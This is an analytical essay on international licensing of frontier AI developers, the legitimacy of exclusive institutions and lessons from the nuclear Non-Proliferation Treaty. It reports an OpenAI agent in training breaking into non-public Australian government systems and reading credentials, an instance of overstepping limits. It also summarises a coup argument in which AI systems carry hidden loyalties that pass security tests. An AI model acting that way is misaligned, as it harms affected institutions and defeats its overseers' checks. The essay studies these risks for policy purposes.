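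Some states can also apply pressure by withholding something others need. Poor countries made some progress against rich countries' farm subsidies partly by refusing to sign trade deals without concessions. Grant and Keohane call this a negotiation constraint rather than accountability, because it does not depend on an agreed standard. Countries in the chip supply chain could bargain in the same way, but Kenya could not. This fits Grant and Keohane's broader conclusion that those who hold the powerful to account "need power themselves".

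### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Outsiders also depend on the host state's own courts, legislature and elections, even though these serve its citizens first. If a small group took over that state, this indirect protection would go too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would make such a takeover easier, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes that obstacle, and the argument describes three routes to power:

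1. A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. The people running an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves. The systems pass their security tests, enter military service and later act for their makers.
3. A few officials or executives gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to build up power until they can stage a coup.

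The first of these routes depends more on how a government uses AI than on how many companies make it. The second becomes easier with a single project, according to Forethought, because fewer independent experts could find the hidden loyalty. The third also becomes easier, because no competitor has a similar system and the project is under no pressure to sell its own. But competition can also make the second route easier, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

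Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments can do the last of these only if more than one company is licensed. A licensing body could also admit auditors from excluded states. These auditors would presumably have less reason than the host state's officials to keep quiet about what they found, but each extra auditor could also leak secrets.

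The probability of such a coup is largely guesswork, because nobody has yet staged one and the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. But the argument does expose a tension in the case for licensing, since a regime that is better at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading also gives its few licence holders exclusive access to them for longer. That access is worth little if open-weight models catch up within half a year.

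### One well-watched project or several

Some people with the same worry think instead that a single project would be easier to control. A government that wanted to stop it would have to persuade fewer people. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could pause to investigate without a domestic rival overtaking them. Having fewer projects also means fewer chances of building something uncontrollable. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gives 5% as an example of the risk per attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts goes wrong is about 23%.

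Others reply that more attempts also mean more chances of success. If one of five companies found a reliable way to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, or produced convincing evidence that standard training methods fail to do so, regulators could hold the other four to that standard. A single project might never find it. The first participant doubted that companies would share valuable methods with competitors, and later added that customers had kept using capable models that blatantly lied. One defender of multiple projects partly agreed and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

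The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as centralising. The critic thought that rules strict enough to control who may train which models, and when, would amount to centralisation. Forethought's side used the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, because their main concern was one organisation having sole control of the technology. A licensing regime falls between these positions because several companies would own the models, but one authority would decide who could make them. It could keep some of the benefits of competition, but the authority would hold a great deal of power and would also need oversight.

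A proposal in the same discussion is meant to keep a single project weak by limiting it to pre-training, safety testing and the further training those tests require. The project could not sell services or lobby politicians, and more than five private companies would adapt and sell its models. This division was reasonable in 2024. But if the SemiAnalysis figures are right, pre-training now takes only a small share of the leading companies' compute, so much of the work that makes a model powerful would happen in the private companies.

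Forethought concludes, with a good deal of uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. This conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce it. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

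Making a project easy to stop gives its host government a check on it. Excluded states such as Australia or Kenya would gain one only if the rules let them see warnings, demand an investigation or vote on a pause.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation environment had the task of finding out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble getting the data and took unauthorised steps. It entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model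 reached patients' records.

The agent got in on 18 June. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, while reviewing its training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It emailed a publicly listed address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and raised it at the UN General Assembly.

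On 6 October Kwon appeared before a 12-member parliamentary committee in Sydney. He apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

The committee's power over OpenAI was limited. Sam Altman declined to appear. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon people within the country, but they have no practical way to make someone in California attend. The committee could question Kwon and recommend new laws, but it could not fine OpenAI for the breach or order it to change how it trains models. It could also do little to check Kwon's answers. He said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites,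 but the evidence was in about 50 petabytes of the company's own data, which its models were helping to review at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Reputational pressure had some effect on OpenAI, which sent a senior executive, began monitoring training runs in real time and promised to notify affected organisations even before it had all the facts. When it found another breach, it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Evidence from a competitor also helped. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, so members could compare OpenAI's account with another developer's. They could not have done so if there had been only one licensed project.

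Legal accountability might follow. By October the government had set up a taskforce and was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting requirement. Australia has some bargaining power because AI companies want it to relax its copyright rules, but it also wants them to invest there. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and most excluded states would be in a weaker position than Australia, a rich American ally whose prime minister could get the world's attention.

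Licensing fewer developers would not have prevented this breach, since any plausible list would include OpenAI. Licence conditions could have helped more. Smith proposes that developers monitor their models after release and report problems, but this agent was still in training, and a report to an American regulator would not necessarily reach the Australian government. A licence could require developers to notify any affected state within 48 hours and let its investigators see the agent's records. The host government would still have to enforce these conditions against one of its own leading companies.

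## What makes an exclusive international institution legitimate

States with no power over a licensing body might still follow its rules if they thought it had a right to make them. This would help the licensed group a great deal, because a government that accepts a ban needs less monitoring than one that only fears the penalty. Supporters of restriction might hope that preventing disasters would win this acceptance even from states without a vote. Survey experiments offer some support, since they find that people reward international organisations for results. But people also care how those organisations make decisions, and it is hard to show that a disaster was prevented.

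### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has a right to rule, which includes the right to make rules and penalize violations. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right, and surveys measure only this belief. A licensing body could be justified in stopping a dangerous training run even if most of the world regarded it as a cartel. It could also be trusted without deserving it.

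The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that the European Union could justify its authority either through democratic participation or by solving problems for its people. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports that other researchers then used his distinction to explain what people believe about international bodies. An institution has output legitimacy when people accept it because it solves the problem it exists to solve, and procedural legitimacy when they accept it because of who takes part and how it decides.

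Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, added the quality of the process itself, which she calls throughput. It includes whether officials are competent, open about their work and willing to consult. This is useful here because a body that denies most states a vote can still publish the reasons for its decisions and treat every applicant alike.

States can also obey for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. If Indonesia followed the rules only because it needed American chips, it would have less reason to follow them once it could buy good Chinese ones. Buchanan and Keohane think moral support lasts longer, because interests change and threats lose credibility.

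### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane first reject three simpler tests. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, and a government that systematically abuses its own citizens cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it is not enough. A weak democracy can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization, so its membership is not very voluntary, and democratic governments tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A world democracy cannot authorise global institutions either, because no political structure or shared public exists to support one.

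They also require less of a legitimate institution than of a just one. People disagree about what global justice requires, and if everyone supported only institutions that met their own ideal, none would get enough support to work. Their standard combines the conditions in this table, which also shows how a small licensing body might fare if it prevented disasters but gave most states no vote.

| Condition | What it requires | How the licensing body might fare |
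|---|---|---|
| Consent of democracies | Ongoing consent from democratic states that respect rights, though not from every one | Doubtful, unless excluded democracies ratify the treaty and can reconsider later |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence | Probably passes, unless its sanctions or use of force endanger people |
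| Comparative benefit | Benefits that people could not otherwise get, with no feasible alternative that does much better | Depends on what else could reduce the risk |
| Institutional integrity | Conduct that roughly matches its stated goals and procedures | At risk if officials go easy on powerful members' companies |
| Reliable information | Enough usable evidence for those who hold it to account | Difficult, because some of the evidence is dangerous to share |
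| Openness to revision | A way for outsiders to challenge its goals and whom it answers to | Fails if only the founders can reopen these questions |

Buchanan and Keohane do not require a legitimate institution to give a vote to everyone it affects. They treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as conditions that count together, so an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the better it meets them. An excluded democracy could consent by ratifying a treaty that gave it no seat, and they suggest that states might reaffirm such treaties periodically to keep the consent current.

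However, a state's consent would count for less if it were given under the threat of losing access to chips, much like a weak country's membership of the World Trade Organization. A licensing body could hardly work without China's agreement, but on this standard the consent of an undemocratic government adds nothing to the body's right to rule.

Whether an institution passes the test of comparative benefit depends on the alternatives. In Gan's model, several labs under one speed limit were far safer than two labs racing. If governments could enforce such a limit, a body that only cut the number of developers to two would have trouble passing. The test also favours existing institutions. An inclusive alternative undermines the legitimacy of an existing exclusive body only if it would do significantly better and states could switch to it without excessive burden.

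Integrity may be the hardest condition to keep meeting. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A licensing body would face similar pressure whenever an American or Chinese company failed a safety test.

Excluded states are most likely to complain that the rules are unfair. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution can benefit everyone while its richer members take an unjustified share, and that people will disagree about how unfair it must be before it loses its right to rule. They therefore require that outsiders be able to contest the terms. They note that the World Bank has long been closely accountable to its largest donors, and that this kind of accountability can preserve an institution's faults. A licensing body accountable only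 to the United States and China would have the same defect. It would have a better claim to legitimacy if an excluded state such as Kenya could see why it granted each licence and force a public review of the criteria, even without a vote on the result.

### Survey experiments on procedure and results

To find out what people reward, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of six groups that read a short favourable statement about an international organisation, for example that the United Nations (UN) holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's handling of military conflict, the UN's work on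 climate change, and the IMF. Averaged over the rounds, all six statements raised confidence:

| Quality in the statement | Type | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Result | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.368 |
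| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

These effects are modest but not trivial. The largest is about the size of the difference between confidence in the UN Security Council and confidence in the IMF among people who read no statement.

The table could lend some support to the case for a small licensing body, because an equal say had the smallest effect and a body can decide openly and efficiently without giving everyone a vote. But effective problem-solving had the second-smallest effect, so the results do not favour output over procedure in general. The order may also be partly due to chance, because the analysis compared each group only with the control group.

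The results for military conflict seem the most relevant to AI safety. In that round, only open decision-making and good effects on domestic democracy raised confidence in the UN by a statistically significant amount. Telling people that the UN solved problems effectively, or that it gave an equal say, made no detectable difference. Each round had less data than the combined analysis, so it could have missed smaller effects.

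The experiment also tested only positive information. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that people react more strongly to negative information than to positive, so learning that their country has no vote might lower an organisation's score by more than 0.256 points. They also cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The Security Council is the best-known organisation of this kind.

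Because each person read about one quality at a time, the experiment cannot show whether good results make up for a bad procedure. Three other survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 participants each, tested this more directly by varying what people heard about both the process and the likely outcome of cooperation against air pollution that crosses European borders. Both affected support. The prospect of good or bad results hardly changed how people judged the process, so results did not substitute for participation. But people were less tolerant of a poor outcome when the process was also poor. This suggests that a fair procedure would be most valuable to a licensing body after a failure. If a licensed company caused a serious accident, states that had helped write the rules might be more tolerant than states that had not.

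People can measure air pollution, which is an important difference from frontier AI. The participants were also Europeans judging cooperation in Europe, and nobody was forbidding their country to develop a technology.

### Public attitudes to AI rules and what governments do

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a more recent experiment, on AI itself, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules. Each person judged nine pairs, covering AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, were written by governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

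The proposal's aim mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large. This gives some support to the idea that people care more about what a rule is for than about who makes it. However, respondents judged a stated aim, with no evidence of whether the rule would achieve it. The experiment also did not vary which countries had a vote or which ones the rules restricted, so "international" could describe either a pact between the United States and China or a treaty that gave 193 states a vote.

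The differences between countries matter more for licensing. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where attitudes follow a country's competitive position. If the same is true of AI, the governments of China and the United States, the two states most likely to host licensed developers, would face the least pressure from their own citizens to share control. Citizens of the excluded states would want international rules, but their governments would have little part in making them.

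These answers are a poor basis for predicting how governments will behave. Lundgren and Tallberg compare major powers' approaches and find that the American one, which emphasises innovation, industry leadership and national flexibility, fits public preferences least well, even among Americans. President Trump's opposition to what he calls globalist regulation of AI does not seem to reflect any strong public demand for national rules.

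Officials and executives may also differ from the public in what they want. In the same survey, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave less weight than others to putting safety before innovation, and more to government authority. For *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed 860 members of elites between 2017 and 2019 because these people create, run and contest international organisations. A minister deciding whether to join a licensing regime will think about chips, trade and military security, whereas survey respondents face no consequences for their answers.

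Public opinion can still limit what governments do. Buchanan and Keohane point to the mass protests against the World Trade Organization, which disrupted its meetings and made its policies politically harder to support. But low confidence in an institution does not show that a government will defy it. Nuclear history offers better evidence than surveys on whether resentment of unequal rules leads states to build what those rules forbid.

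### When success is invisible

Dellmuth and colleagues could tell people that an organisation solved problems, but a licensing body would have to convince them that it did, even though its main achievement would be that nothing terrible had happened.

To see how little a quiet record proves, imagine a government in an excluded state that considers three explanations equally likely. The danger may be real and the regime effective, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year. The danger may be real and the regime useless, in which case the chance is 5%. Or the danger may have been greatly exaggerated, and the chance was only ever 0.1%. If ten years then pass without a disaster, the government should revise its beliefs as follows:

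| Explanation | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief at the start | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, effective regime | 90% | 33% | 36% |
| Real danger, useless regime | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| Exaggerated danger | 99% | 33% | 40% |

After a decade of complete success, the government is barely more confident that the regime works. Its belief that nobody needed the regime in the first place grows most. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an effective regime leaves more risk than the sceptics thought existed without one. A regime that works could therefore lose support over time, especially among states that gave up an industry for it.

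Licensing bodies could show some of their work by reporting failed safety tests, refused licences, blocked training runs and near misses. But reports of near misses might frighten the public as much as reassure them, so officials would be tempted to publish few of them. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker do the same.

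Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders often cannot tell whether an international institution is achieving its goals, because insiders know more than they do. Outsiders can more easily tell whether the institution answers their questions. If it persistently refuses to provide the information they would need to judge it, they can presume that it is not legitimate. This presumption is harder to apply to AI, because a licensing body can have a good reason to withhold information.

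As a compromise, cleared inspectors from excluded states could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only their conclusions. Australia's parliament had no such inspector when it questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach. Buchanan and Keohane also expect institutions to behave better when many independent groups each hold a little information about them, because officials cannot predict what those groups will piece together. Licensing could weaken this check by leaving fewer experts outside the licensed companies.

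The claim that results can replace participation is especially weak for a safety regime, because a government excluded from AI licensing would need some part in the process to learn whether licensing had produced any results. In trade, a government without a vote can at least count its exports.

### Democratic objections and the argument from urgency

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance mainly by its outcomes. They argue that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, which much of existing global AI governance lacks. On this view, even a licensing body that never made a mistake would be illegitimate without that minimum. Its decisions would also require value judgments. Experts can estimate how much a slower pace reduces the risk of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide how many years of medical progress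 people in Nigeria or Peru should give up in exchange.

Supporters of restriction can reply that if a dangerous capability might arrive within a year or two, a few governments may have to act first and consult the rest later. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances even though it fails one or two of their substantive conditions. This requires that no alternative institution is feasible, that the situation without any institution is sufficiently grim, and that there is reason to believe the institution has the resources and political will to correct its failings. They apply this exception to moral acceptability, benefit and integrity. Extending it to the exclusion of most states goes further than they do, but seems reasonable because they treat democratic consent as a strong presumption, not an absolute requirement.

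Estimates of how dangerous the alternative would be differ widely, with Forethought's far below Gan's figures for racing labs. Because the emergency would justify the licensed group's privileges, outsiders would need to review the group's own estimate of the risk.

An exclusive institution would also have to show that a more inclusive body could not act in time. Negotiating with 193 governments is slow, which is a reasonable argument for having a small group of founders but a much weaker one for denying other states a vote once the body exists. The draft treaty includes an emergency power to tighten the training limit, but the change lasts only 30 days unless a mostly elected council approves it. This would allow fast action without permanent exclusion.

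The will to correct the exclusion looks doubtful at present, since the White House opposes global governance of AI. Correcting it would also conflict with one of the better arguments for starting small, that founders can keep their rules strict if states that join later lack the votes to change them. If urgency is the excuse for leaving states out at the start, those states should be able to reopen the rules when they join, which might weaken them.

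"Temporary" also needs a definition. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, long enough for a country to lose most of the engineers who could have built a frontier model. An arrangement that continues until its founders choose to end it could easily become permanent. One that lapsed after three years unless a majority of the excluded states renewed it would be more credibly temporary. It would also be riskier, because those states could demand major concessions in return for renewal, and companies that expected the limits to lapse might prepare to race as soon as the limits ended.

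## Whether the NPT's two classes of states drove proliferation

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Only four states have built nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, far fewer than we would expect if unequal rules drove excluded states to build what the rules forbid. Fear of a particular enemy explains most of those four decisions better than resentment of the treaty does. The inequality has done more damage to cooperation, because states that feel cheated are reluctant to accept tighter rules.

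### What the treaty gives and demands

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The cut-off date closes the list for good. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, contains these main terms:

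| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | Must not make, receive or seek help to make them |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no nuclear material to weapons |
| IV | May use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and must help others to do so | The same |
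| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger their supreme interests | The same |

Under the NPT, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would work towards giving up theirs. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, many people at the time doubted that the other states would renounce nuclear weapons forever while five kept them, so the treaty had to include the promise. But Article VI, which contains the promise, sets no deadline, and any amendment to the treaty needs the approval of all five.

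Almost every state belongs to the NPT today, but it had only 64 members in 1970 (Carnegie Endowment 2005), and France and China did not join until 1992.

### Dates and cases

The inequality hypothesis is that the treaty's reservation of nuclear weapons for five states made the weapons a status symbol and gave every other state a grievance. If this is right, states should have acquired nuclear weapons faster after 1968 than before. The treaty's most vocal critics should also have been the most likely to build them, even when they faced no serious military threat.

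By the end of 1967 six states had the bomb, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it. A new state had acquired it every three or four years. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built it since, or about one state every 15 years. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 but gave them up. Sweden and Switzerland had both studied building a bomb before 1968 and probably could have built one, but they accepted second-class status and joined the NPT. The Carnegie Endowment found that more countries had abandoned weapons programmes since the treaty took effect than had begun them.

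The slowdown does not prove that the treaty worked. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, compared with the 20 to 25 predicted in the 1960s (cited in Scheinman 2021), but those predictions may have been too pessimistic. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter (2010) argues that later forecasts of a chain reaction of new nuclear states took too little account of why governments had given weapons up. Still, if the treaty's two classes of states had driven proliferation, the rate should have risen, so its fall counts against that hypothesis whether or not the treaty caused it.

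The individual cases, including suspected programmes, don't fit it well either. Historians disagree about several of the motives in this table:

| State | Position in the treaty | What it did | Probable main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Began a reactor in the late 1950s and probably had weapons by 1967 | Survival among hostile neighbours |
| India | Never joined | Studied a bomb after China's first test in 1964, then tested in 1974 and 1998 | China, along with status and resentment |
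| Pakistan | Never joined | Started in 1972 and tested in 1998 | India, which had just defeated it in a war |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six bombs and dismantled them before joining | Isolation and fear of Soviet-backed forces |
| Iraq | Member since 1969 | Ran a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991 | Iran, Israel and regional leadership |
| Libya | Member since 1975 | Bought equipment in secret and gave up the programme in 2003 | Israel and regional status |
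| North Korea | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | First tested in 2006 | The United States and South Korea |
| Syria | Member since 1969 | Apparently built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Probably Israel |
| Iran | Member since 1970 | Ran a weapons programme until 2003, according to American intelligence, which Iran denies | Iraq at first, later Israel and the United States |

Israel's programme began about ten years before the NPT existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it. India's first studies also predated the treaty. Pakistan long offered to join if India did, which suggests that it cared more about India than about the privileges the treaty gave Britain or France.

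The five states that pursued or may have pursued nuclear weapons as members are a different kind of failure. They had accepted the unequal terms, and for years inspectors looked mainly at the sites that governments declared. But *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty, though it had secretly separated some plutonium while still a member.

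### Security, status and resentment

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations. In the security model, a state builds a bomb because a rival threatens it, and its bomb then threatens another state. China armed against the United States and the Soviet Union, India against China, and Pakistan against India. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for a bomb because it serves their own careers or budgets. In the norms model, leaders want a bomb, or refuse one, because of how that choice reflects on their country. France saw its bomb as proof that it was still a great power.

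Sagan accepted that security best explains the largest number of cases. Resentment is not one of his three models. It fits most closely with norms, but his account of norms counts against the inequality hypothesis. In his view, the treaty changed what the bomb symbolized. Testing one in 1960 placed a state among the great powers, but by the 1990s a state that wanted one risked becoming an outcast, which helped to persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons on its soil. An unequal rule can therefore lower the prestige of what it forbids, provided that most states think the rule is worth keeping.

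The best evidence for resentment comes from India. A few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, who advised the prime minister and soon became foreign minister, defended them in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the five recognized nuclear states could not treat nuclear weapons as essential to their own security and illegitimate for everyone else. In his view, the treaty's members made this discrimination permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

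Singh also gave security reasons. China had the bomb and was helping Pakistan, and India had sought protection from the great powers in the 1960s without getting it. His prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had given President Clinton much the same reasons in a letter that became public within days of the tests. Neither document shows for certain what the government really thought, because a complaint about discrimination wins sympathy from other excluded states, and a complaint about China was likely to be well received in Washington.

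India's resentment of the treaty's inequality may be impossible to separate from its fear of China. A treaty that banned nuclear weapons for everyone would have removed China's arsenal, and with it both the unequal treatment and much of the threat. The NPT instead recognised the arsenal of a country that had beaten India in a war in 1962. An equal ban would have done less for Israel, whose enemies had large armies and no nuclear weapons, or for Pakistan, which feared India's bigger army. Even if the inequality explains India's entire programme, and Pakistan's as a reaction to India's, it accounts for only two of today's nine nuclear-armed states.

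Equality between neighbours seems to matter more than equality with the great powers. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as a set of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Both rivals would be safer if neither had the bomb, but each fears being the only one without it. The superpowers can change this choice with threats and bribes, some of them private deals with single states. The dilemma disappeared for Argentina and Brazil, which set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Neither had to worry about the other, and both later joined the NPT although they remained unequal to the United States.

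### What the statistics can and cannot show

NPT members have pursued nuclear weapons much less often than non-members. This may be weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because governments choose whether to join. In a hypothetical world of 150 states, 140 have no interest in the bomb and sign. The other ten stay out to keep the option open, and five of them start programmes. No members and half of the non-members then pursue the bomb, although the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

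NPT membership is hard to interpret, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. Some members never wanted the bomb. Others did, but joined under pressure and then found it too hard to cheat. In a third group, one government ratified the treaty and a later one regretted it. Iran's present rulers, for example, inherited their membership from the Shah. Researchers cannot tell these groups apart, because a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to behave like one that doesn't. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies that CSIS lists, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

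In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from countries' likelihood of joining it. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched country-years (one country in one year) that were similar except that one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

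The matching can only use factors that researchers can measure, which excludes secret intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse the result. Kaplow (2015) suggests using governments' choices across many nonproliferation agreements to estimate what they want, since several choices together reveal more than a single one does.

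Even a perfect comparison of members with non-members could not show whether inequality drove proliferation, because both groups lived in a world where five states had special rights. If that privilege provoked India into staying out and building a bomb, the comparison would count India as a non-member that proliferated, and the treaty would look more effective. The figures are good evidence that membership restrained the states that joined, but they cannot measure how many states stayed out because of the unequal terms.

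### Who enforced the inequality

Members may also have held back because they feared American sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. But after the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection no longer started new ones.

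Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed understates how well the threat of sanctions works, because governments that are deterred never start a programme. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on the United States, expect sanctions and never begin. The other two don't depend on it, so they go ahead and stay under sanctions for years. The imposed sanctions failed both times, but the threat worked in eight cases out of ten. Bell (2023) also credits the threat of sanctions with deterring new programmes. Security guarantees helped too. Research by Bleek and Lorber (2014), reported by Gartzke and Kroenig, supports the idea that states with a guarantee have less reason to build their own weapons.

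*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) examines why the two superpowers, otherwise opposed on almost everything, cooperated on nonproliferation. It compares a game-theoretic model with documents on the treaty's origins and its enforcement by the superpowers. Each superpower had learnt that allies with their own bombs become harder to control. If only one pressed its allies not to build bombs, the other could exploit the quarrel, but if both did, neither lost by it and they could share the effort. In an early example from 1977, the Soviet Union noticed preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and told the Americans, who pressed South Africa to stop.

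Coe and Vaynman's argument combines two common views of the treaty, as a fair bargain and as a cartel. The superpowers had to coerce a few states, as a cartel would. They could do so only because most states complied willingly, partly because those states expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. In one of the reviews in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the model neglects the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the rough nuclear balance that the superpowers had reached by then.

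Enforcement also depended on who the offender was. In another of those reviews, Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "now set that aside for the time being". In 2008 the states that control nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India had stayed outside the treaty and built bombs, yet it now received many of the civil benefits that non-nuclear members had given up the bomb to get.

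### Whether failure to disarm weakens support

The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT have not disarmed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) examines whether the failure to disarm makes proliferation more likely.

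He distinguishes a direct link from an indirect one. A state might build a bomb in response to the weapons of one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, or frustrated states might refuse to help enforce the rules, leaving a third country with fewer obstacles to building one. Critics reply that there is no link, because governments worry about regional rivals, or that American disarmament would instead increase proliferation by frightening allies into arming themselves.

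The critics' main evidence is that the United States and Russia made deep cuts to their arsenals after the Cold War without any visible rise in support for nonproliferation. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a Belfer Center summary of his own article, Knopf answers that this is the wrong test because non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the NPT's five nuclear states mean to keep some forever. A better test would be what happens when the five carry out steps they have agreed to, such as the 13 that NPT members adopted in 2000. U.S. ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests would be a particularly clear signal.

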